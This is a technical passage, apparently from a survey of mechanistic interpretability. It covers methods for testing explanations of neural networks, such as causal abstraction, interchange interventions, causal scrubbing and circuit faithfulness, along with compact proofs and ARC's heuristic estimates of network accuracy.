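This suggests that the concepts are learnable, but four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice. A comparison group that studied strong moves unrelated to the concepts would help separate the two effects. The players also learned from examples rather than a stated rule, so the gain doesn't show that anyone could explain the concepts. Their answers were scored against AlphaZero's own moves, so a higher score means that a player had become better at predicting AlphaZero. Analysis by an unrelated engine or results in real games could show whether the ideas are good chess.

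In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart argues that to understand something in the world with a network's help, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct. The person must also accept the explanation with good reason and be able to draw conclusions from it, such as what would happen if the facts were slightly different. Beisbart argues that a network's predictions alone seldom provide this, because scientists usually don't know whether the network contains an explanation. Networks can still supply information that helps scientists find one.

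An accurate description of a network may still be false about the world. The formula with cos(cos(2.19m₁)) was a fair summary of the forces that the orbit transformer predicted, but it doesn't describe the forces on real planets. Researchers need evidence from outside the network before they treat an extracted mechanism as a fact about its domain. The mechanism should predict new observations that rival mechanisms do not. Where possible, researchers should also change the supposed cause in the real system and check that the predicted effect follows.

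Levine and colleagues hope that AutoHebb will suggest how brains learn. In one encouraging result, prolonged practice on a single pair of items disrupts the rankings learned by many models, but not those learned by animals or by AutoHebb networks. This is a reason to test the idea in animals, though other mechanisms could produce the same behaviour. The idealised algorithm changes an item's rank only after an error. If researchers recorded a neural signal for rank that shifted as much after correct choices as after errors, the brain would have to be using a different rule.

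## Testing the explanation by intervention

To test whether a network follows the same steps as a program, researchers change an intermediate value in the program, make the matching change in the network, and check whether the two outputs still agree. Deciding which change in the network matches is the hard part, and the main objections to these tests concern that choice.

### Causal abstraction

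These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory that treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is the high-level model, with variables such as "a + b", and the network is the low-level model, with activations as its variables. A map between the models specifies which activations represent each high-level variable and how to read its value from them.

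Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, then run the algorithm with it. If the two sides agree for every permitted intervention, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

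Most tests use interchange interventions, which patch activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The algorithm predicts exactly what the output should then be.

### An interchange test by hand

Suppose a network has two units, u = a + b and v = c, and outputs u + v. One hypothesis is that it calculates (a + b) + c and stores a + b in u. A rival hypothesis is that it calculates a + (b + c) and stores b + c in v. Both give the right total for any three numbers. The base input is 1, 2, 3, with a total of 6, and the source input is 5, 1, 2, with a total of 8.

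| Hypothesis | Copied from the source | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b) + c, with a + b in u | u = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Pass |
| a + (b + c), with b + c in v | v = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Fail |

In the second row, the algorithm takes b + c = 3 from the source and a = 1 from the base, so it predicts 4. The network gives 5 because v holds only c.

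Researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that this measure reduces to an ordinary comparison of outputs if the base and the source are always the same input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a score of 100 per cent as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate abstraction.

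A correct algorithm can fail the test because the map from its variables to the network's units is wrong. Suppose another network stores h₁ = a + b + 3c and h₂ = a + b − c, and outputs half their sum, which is a + b + c. For the same two inputs, (h₁, h₂) is (12, 0) in the base run and (12, 4) in the source run. Copying h₁ gives an output of 6 and copying h₂ gives 8, but the first hypothesis predicts 9. The network does represent a + b and c separately, but each as a combination of both units, with a + b = (h₁ + 3h₂)/4 and c = (h₁ − h₂)/4. If we replace a + b with the source's 6, keep c at 3 and convert back, we get h₁ = 15 and h₂ = 3, which give the predicted output of 9.

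*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) automates the search for such combinations. Its method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the activations such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates gives the outputs the algorithm predicts. In one test, a network sees two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues report that no groups of whole neurons corresponded to the two checks, but a rotation revealed them.

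### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis with swaps that should not change the output if the hypothesis is correct. If u holds only a + b, then replacing it with u from any other input with the same a + b should give the same output. For the base input 1, 2, 3, we can take u from 0, 3, 9 and v from 7, 7, 3, and the output is still 6. If the hypothesis were that u holds only a, we could take u from 1, 8, 0, which has the same a. That would make u equal to 9 and the output 12, so the hypothesis would fail.

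Scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, and parts of the network that the hypothesis leaves out receive activations from random inputs. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. An interchange test on one variable leaves the rest of the network in place, so it can succeed while most of the calculation remains unexplained. Scrubbing penalises such omissions but can't detect unnecessary detail. A hypothesis that u stores a and b separately permits only swaps between inputs with the same a and the same b. These swaps don't reduce performance, so the hypothesis passes even though the network keeps only the sum. At the extreme, a hypothesis that every activation depends on every detail of the input permits no swaps and always passes.

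### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A researcher who has a circuit but not the full algorithm can't make predictions this exact. Wang and colleagues used three weaker criteria for the indirect object circuit. Let F(X) be the average task score when the researcher keeps the components in X and ablates the rest. M is the whole network, C is the circuit and K is any part of the circuit.

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M).
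- Completeness: F(C without K) is close to F(M without K), for every K.
- Minimality: for each component in C, there is some K such that removing the component as well as K changes the circuit's score substantially.

Testing for completeness exposes missing backups. A circuit that included the name mover heads but not their backups could be faithful, but removing the name movers would ruin the circuit's performance and hardly affect the full model's. A circuit of 26 heads has 67 million subsets K, too many to check, so researchers test a selection.

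A circuit can also be faithful on average but disagree with the network on individual prompts. If its logit difference is too high on half the prompts and too low on the other half, its average may still match the network's exactly. A stricter measure, circuit error, is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the network give different answers.

The scores also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the network. Suppose that on plural sentences, a network's logit for "are" is 4 higher than its logit for "is". A proposed circuit contributes 3 of this difference, and a component outside it contributes the other 1. On singular sentences, that component instead raises "is" by 1 relative to "are". If the researcher sets the component's output to zero, the difference on plural sentences falls to 3, but if they replace it with the component's output on a singular sentence, the difference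 falls to 2.

| What replaces the outside component | Preference for "are" | Logit difference kept | Probability kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its average on plural sentences | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | 3 | 75% | 97% | 100% |
| Its activation on a singular sentence | 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported in 2024 that the faithfulness scores of published circuits, including the indirect object circuit, are highly sensitive to such choices. The scores depend, for instance, on whether the researcher ablates whole components or only the connections between them. Wang's figure of 87 per cent is therefore specific to mean ablation and logit differences.

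The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, standardizes these choices so that researchers can compare methods. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's importance or learned which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search was best at locating an algorithm's variables, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better at this than plain neurons.

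The language model Llama 3.1 8B correctly adds two-digit numbers more than 99 per cent of the time, so it presumably keeps track of whether to carry a one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Parasite Features* that no rotation aligned the model with this carry variable. The benchmark ranks methods by intervention tests like those above, so a method that passed them spuriously would also rank highly.

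### Many explanations that pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and learned to compute whether its two inputs differ, the same task that the two-unit networks a − 2b and c + d perform.

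They searched for explanations in two ways, one starting from the network and the other from the algorithm. In the first, they ran every possible sub-network by itself and found 85 that made no errors. For each one, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values fitted the neurons' activations. The sub-networks had an average of 536 possible interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms got perfect scores, in 159 different placements altogether.

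Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

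The circuit counts exaggerate the number of different explanations. The search counts two circuits separately even if they differ by only one harmless connection, and a task with four basic input pairs places few constraints on an explanation. But near-duplicate circuits can't account for the other result, in which two different algorithms both scored 100 per cent on the same network. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would help. In their experiments, simplicity never narrowed the candidates to one, and they see little reason to reject a different explanation only because it uses one more neuron.

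Researchers have met the same problem outside exhaustive searches. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention two teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that can't both be right, though each looked valid. They suggest preferring explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that any small change would lower the value of

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

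An explanation with a special exception for each awkward result fits the data well, but each exception adds to its complexity.

### Maps that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, pushed the problem further by allowing the map to be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

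- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer gives different activations for different inputs.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each layer keeps all inputs distinct, so its activations identify both the base and the source. For each pair of base and source, the algorithm specifies an output, and infinitely many settings of the activations produce that output. The map can therefore assign each pair its own such setting and still be invertible. When the researcher makes a swap and converts back, the network receives the setting assigned to that pair and produces the right answer.

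The network with u = a + b and v = c does not meet the condition about distinct inputs. The inputs 5, 1, 2 and 1, 5, 2 both give u = 6 and v = 2, although b + c is 3 for the first and 7 for the second, so no map, however complicated, can recover b + c from u and v. Large networks seldom merge inputs in this way. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all its inputs distinct if it calculates with unlimited precision.

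The theorem applies only to networks that solve the task, but the team also tested an untrained network. They trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the non-linear ones. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations worked much less well in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier layers, while a non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent in all three. With the untrained network, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent.

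They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose only variable was the order in which the names appeared. Non-linear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage of training. We can't use a test to find out what a network has learned if the score is the same before and after the network learns the task.

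Not every alignment succeeded in practice. One algorithm for the two-pair task, which carries the first object forward unchanged, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. A non-linear map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99 per cent on those same examples, so the team thinks the map was too small to fit the algorithm in general. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data.

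### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results offer some support for this, since the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Geiger and colleagues also knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although small recurrent networks sometimes do. But this restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis. If an algorithm fails the test, we can't tell whether the network doesn't use it or uses it but stores its variables non-linearly.

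Linear maps can also let a false hypothesis pass the test. Suppose we add a third unit, w = b, to the network with u = a + b and v = c, and w has no effect on the output. The hypothesis that the network calculates a + (b + c) failed before, but now we can read a as u − w and b + c as v + w. For the base input 1, 2, 3, this gives a = 1, b + c = 5 and w = 2. We replace b + c with the source's 3 and convert back, which gives u = 1 + 2 = 3 and v = 3 − 2 = 1. The output is 4, as the hypothesis predicts. The same map works for every base and source, so the hypothesis scores 100 per cent, even though the network never adds b to c and we could delete w without changing any of its answers.

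*Parasite Features* calls this kind of false positive a parasite feature. It links an activation direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that changes the output, although the network doesn't connect the two. The researchers produced one deliberately, using rotations followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they found a map through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "the woman are".

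The same kind of map appeared to find the carried 1 in Llama, which rotations had missed. When the team removed the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Self-repair might have hidden some of the damage, but the team could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a carry does not do in ordinary addition. In the two parasitic cases, the direction that distinguished the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output, whereas the two directions lined up for a feature that Pythia does use, whether the subject is singular or plural.

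### New inputs and several valid explanations

Testing the map on new kinds of input guards better against the map simply storing a table of answers. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still scored 100 per cent on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. With this change, the results again differed between a network that had learned the task and one that had not.

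Alignments that carry over to new inputs are also useful for prediction. In research described by Geiger and colleagues, linear alignments helped predict how language models would behave on variants of a task. One task was to judge whether a price falls between two numbers, and a variant gave the price in a different currency. But new inputs don't expose every mistake. The map that used the idle unit w works for any three numbers, so only deleting w would reveal the problem.

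Another reply is that several explanations can be acceptable at once. Méloux's team mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to count any successful alignment as an implementation of the algorithm if the goal is to control a fixed behaviour, because the alignment shows how to manipulate the network. They ask for more if the goal is to predict behaviour in new situations.

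Accepting two explanations is reasonable when they make the same predictions about every experiment, as the two formulations of mechanics do. The rival accounts of the three-unit network make different predictions about deleting w. If the network needed w to find a + (b + c), deleting it should cause errors, but it causes none. Researchers should therefore look for an experiment that would distinguish two explanations before they accept both.

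### What a passed test supports

Passing an interchange test shows that changing certain activations changes the output as the algorithm predicts, on inputs like those tested and with the stated map. To say that the network uses the algorithm, researchers also need to show that removing those activations damages performance, allowing for self-repair. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the network and with an absurd algorithm, such as one that makes verbs agree with gender. Even then, another algorithm may fit equally well.

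The formula for modular addition meets the most important of these conditions, since removing its ten wave directions made the network worse than guessing. The account of how Llama carries the one does not meet that condition, because researchers know how to change the tens digit of the model's answers but have not yet found how the model carries.

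## Measuring what the explanation leaves out

An explanation can pass every intervention test that researchers try and still cover only part of what a network does. One way to measure the missing part is to see how much of the network's accuracy we can work out from the explanation and the weights, without running the network on a large set of inputs. We can do this with a compact proof, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, or a mechanistic estimate, which gives a best guess.

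### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies 151 small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no neurons, and their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number, and copies what it attends to. For the sequence 7, 20, 12, 19, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 20 and 23 per cent to 19, so 20 gets the highest score.

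A computer can run the network on all of the about 16.8 million possible sequences. This proves the exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. A good explanation should let us prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than trying every sequence. The proof has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so it must assume the worst about anything it doesn't check. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most damaging values.

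The team wrote 102 proof strategies that use the explanation to different degrees. The "cubic" proof, for example, uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.

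| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with the simplest treatment of attention | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone who accepts the explanation would still have to fill in by observation. Shorter proofs generally leave fewer such numbers, but they also give weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to the idealised pattern, although the correlation was moderate (R² of 0.41 in the clearest case).

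### Why small errors add up

A short proof often has to take the worst case for each part of the network separately, even if those cases can't occur together. Suppose one part adds y to the right answer's lead and another subtracts y, where y is either 0 or 10. The two always cancel, but minimising each separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, so the proof can guarantee only that the lead falls by no more than 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the shared portion from one part to the other before taking the minimum. On average, this raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

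That remedy requires knowing what the parts share, but many of the leftover errors look like noise, with no shared structure to use. If 100 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that can't rule out matching signs has to allow for 1. The team encountered this when simplifying the tables of weights that determine attention. Simplifying the product of the tables caused only a small error. When they simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

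Depth makes the problem worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs many layers from one list of features. If ε is the bound on the error after one layer, then

next ε = Kε + new error,

where K is the most that the next layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and over 100 after ten. For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

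Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalising such overlaps during training raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 60 per cent, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Crosscoders trained to be easier to analyse may therefore give better bounds, but the gap for whole language models is still large.

### Proofs for arithmetic and permutations

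Proofs have gone further in networks with known mathematical structure. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add modulo 59 using the "pizza" algorithm. They found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one rectangle under a curve. The total area of the rectangles approximates an integral whose exact value is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), a score that is highest when c is the correct answer.

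When the team tried every input, this approximation was off by only 3 to 5 per cent. Without doing so, the upper bounds they could prove on the error were 48 to 70 per cent. The rectangles are too crowded in some places and too sparse in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the team had no quick way to prove by how much.

The same study found an omission in the pizza account itself. That account multiplies each score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs, so the right answer would score barely higher than the others. In the real network, most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which raises the right answer's score for exactly those pairs.

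Proofs can also help to choose between explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five items into one. Two earlier papers, one of them *A Toy Model of Universality*, had proposed different mechanisms for such networks. Wu's team found structure that both had missed and used it to build an idealised model of each network. They calculated how far the right answer led the others in the idealised model, then checked that the real network differed too little from the model to reverse that lead.

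This proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. The team could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This difference is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete, at least for those networks. For the others, a low bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the proof underestimates the network's accuracy.

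### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. Without a proof, we can still guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random until somebody finds a pattern. A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's accuracy that we deduce from its weights in the same way, treating whatever we can't explain as random rather than assuming the worst.

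Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives such an estimate for the kind of network Gross and colleagues studied. According to ARC, the estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But it is not a guarantee, and an unnoticed pattern could make it wrong.

Random sampling is the natural alternative to a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy. If the accuracy is p, testing the network on N random inputs gives an estimate with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. For an accuracy of 95.3 per cent and 1,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that there is always a mechanistic method that does at least as well with the same amount of computation, if given suitable advice about the network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle.

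The method may run the network on some inputs, but it can't assume they are typical. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, and 100 random inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method would use 1 as the output for those 100 inputs and keep the estimate of 0 for the others until there was a reason to change it. The advice could also simply contain the answer, so ARC requires the method to answer randomly chosen questions about the network rather than one fixed in advance.

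### Surprise accounting

ARC's other way to judge an explanation, surprise accounting, puts the length of the explanation and the accuracy it fails to explain in the same unit:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability P has a surprise of log₂(1/P) bits. For example, ARC built a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. If each output were equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, this result would have a surprise of 256 bits.

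| What the explanation mentions | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3). In the full pattern, one half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR of the two is always TRUE.

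ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. A lookup table can therefore be a good explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total. But the total depends on which alternatives we consider possible. For example, noticing the OR gate adds one bit only if the gate had to be either AND or OR.

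### A network with ten weights

In January 2026, ARC released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as test cases for complete explanations. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three recurrent networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest network has two hidden units and reads x₀, then x₁. ARC first rescaled the units, which changes none of the answers, so that the input weights are exactly 1 and −1. After the first number, the units hold h = max(0, x₀) and k = max(0, −x₀). After the second, they hold

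u = max(0, −ph + qk + x₁)

v = max(0, rh − sk − x₁).

The weights p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. Four output weights turn u and v into a score for each position. Because of the signs of those weights, the second position's score minus the first's is

D = Bv − Au,

where A and B are positive. The network is right if D is positive when x₀ is larger than x₁ and negative when it is smaller.

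ARC also built a perfect version by hand, in which all ten weights have size 1. In that version, u = max(0, x₁ − x₀) and v = max(0, x₀ − x₁), the same two units as in the small network c + d. For the inputs 3 and 1, u is 0, v is 2 and D is 4, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained weights are less tidy, but each unit is either zero or a weighted sum. The possible inputs therefore divide into six regions, and D follows a single linear formula in each.

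| First number | Second number | Active units | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below px₀ | v | B(rx₀ − x₁), always positive |
| Positive | Between px₀ and rx₀ | Both | (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Positive | Above rx₀ | u | A(px₀ − x₁), always negative |
| Negative | Above sx₀ | u | A(qx₀ − x₁), always negative |
| Negative | Between qx₀ and sx₀ | Both | (Aq + Bs)x₀ − (A + B)x₁ |
| Negative | Below qx₀ | v | B(sx₀ − x₁), always positive |

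D always has the right sign in the four regions with one active unit. The other two regions contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. D changes sign in the right place in those regions only if its two coefficients are equal. This doesn't require all the weights to be 1. For instance, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2 would work if A and B are equal. In the trained network, the coefficients match to about 1 part in 2,048 in both regions.

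A mismatch of 1 part in 2,048 is enough to predict the error rate. It tilts the boundary by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin, so the network is wrong in two thin wedges with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws both numbers from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. The share of inputs in the wedges is therefore 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured error rate. This calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise.

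ARC's count of the surprise has three parts:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of p, q, r and s is larger than 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one active unit.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. The middle 4 bits seem to be counted twice, since the ratio of the coefficients in those regions is r, p, q or s, so 36 bits should be enough. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation that produced the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure this amount, so calling the 40-bit explanation a full understanding is partly a judgement.

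### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. Even for a network this small, checking every region separately would make the explanation too long, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

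The third network has 16 units and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ARC looked for units with a recognisable function. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 approximately follow the rules

new n₂ = max(0, n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = max(0, x − n₂ − n₄).

Units 6 and 7 read from these two:

new n₆ = max(0, n₂ − x)

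new n₇ = max(0, n₂ + n₄ − x).

| Input | n₂ | n₄ | n₂ + n₄ | n₆ | n₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The sum n₂ + n₄ is always the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers have been negative. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised the record, and unit 2 holds the previous record. With these rounded weights, we can prove this for any sequence. Unit 7 holds the gap between the record and the latest input. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the input just before the latest one. In the third row, it ignores the 5 and compares 1 with 2. Unit 1 similarly ignores the input two places before the latest.

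Such "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because the maximum drops to the second-largest number only when the largest is left out. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten maxima with 22 hidden units and is 99 per cent accurate.

The hand-built network shows one way to do the task, but the trained network has only 16 units and must do something at least partly different. Most of the 11 units that ARC did not explain have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The rounding also matters more as the calculation gets longer, because the stored record fades if the weight that maintains it is slightly below 1. When ARC released the collection, it had no estimate of the 95.3 per cent that could compete with sampling, and it challenged other researchers to find one.

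### Attempts since the release

Readers of the announcement soon made some progress. One found that the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely followed a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depended on how long ago the largest had appeared (R² of 0.992). This reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce that pattern, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

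Another reader found that removing almost any unit badly damaged accuracy, so the unexplained units matter too. The hidden state seemed to move along a spiral as the network read the list, and the output weights turned the state's angle into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, indicated whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. When the reader set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers.

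ARC asked whether this could become an estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing the patterns from the weights, not just observing them. The reader then worked out how the calculation simplifies when the active units at each step are known, but did not produce an estimate. Since then, nobody appears to have published an estimate that matches sampling.

There has been more progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. For instance, if the sum entering a unit is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, its average output can be calculated without sampling and is about 0.4. The method also tracks how units' activations vary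 together and how far they depart from a normal distribution.

In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers of the same width, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and with eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. The method works because the weights are random, and its designers leave trained networks as an open problem. ARC also expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than the networks tested here, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

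In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve these methods, noting that estimates for trained networks were still challenging "even for tiny models". The first phase used random networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *predicting a network without running* that purely analytic methods lost to carefully designed sampling. One team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard analytic method would have finished about fifth.

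The second phase, which closed on 17 October, used 16 layers of 1,024 units, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This shape should suit analytic methods better, since jamesrahenry's measurements suggest that at that width they keep beating sampling past a depth of 48 layers. But success in that phase would not explain the 432-weight network, whose weights came from training.

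### Whether understanding requires this much

Someone can understand a mechanism without being able to calculate how often it fails. For example, we can use the account of units 2 and 4 to predict what they will hold after any sequence, but we can't estimate accuracy from it. In the pizza networks, the provable bound on the error was at least ten times the actual error. Most of that gap comes from the difficulty of proving that errors cancel, and little from ignorance of the main mechanism.

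It may also be possible to meet the standard without anyone understanding the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour compact proofs because they reward accuracy and simplicity together, but simplicity here means a short computation, which people may still find hard to follow. ARC goes further and expects that a full explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

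Accuracy is also a single number, so an estimate of it could be right because two mistakes in the explanation cancel. This is why ARC tests its methods on many versions of a network with noise added to the weights. A method that passes this test may still not identify which inputs the network gets wrong. An explanation of how the smaller numbers interfere with the two largest might predict individual mistakes well before it gave a competitive estimate of accuracy, and would arguably be more useful to someone trying to understand the network.

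Still, requiring an estimate exposes gaps that are easy to miss. A hand-built network with 99 per cent accuracy could easily be mistaken for an explanation of a trained network with 95.3 per cent, until one tries to derive the lower figure and finds that most of the trained units are unexplained. Failing to match sampling therefore shows that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is wrong or useless. Researchers disagree about how much completeness is worth pursuing, as part of a wider dispute over ambitious goals in the field.

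The standard is easiest to justify for rare failures, ARC's main concern. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe and to train the system until that estimate is acceptably low. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one case. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million inputs and multiply the results. If the conditions instead tended to occur together, the product would be far too low, so the explanation would have to establish that they are independent as well as identify them.

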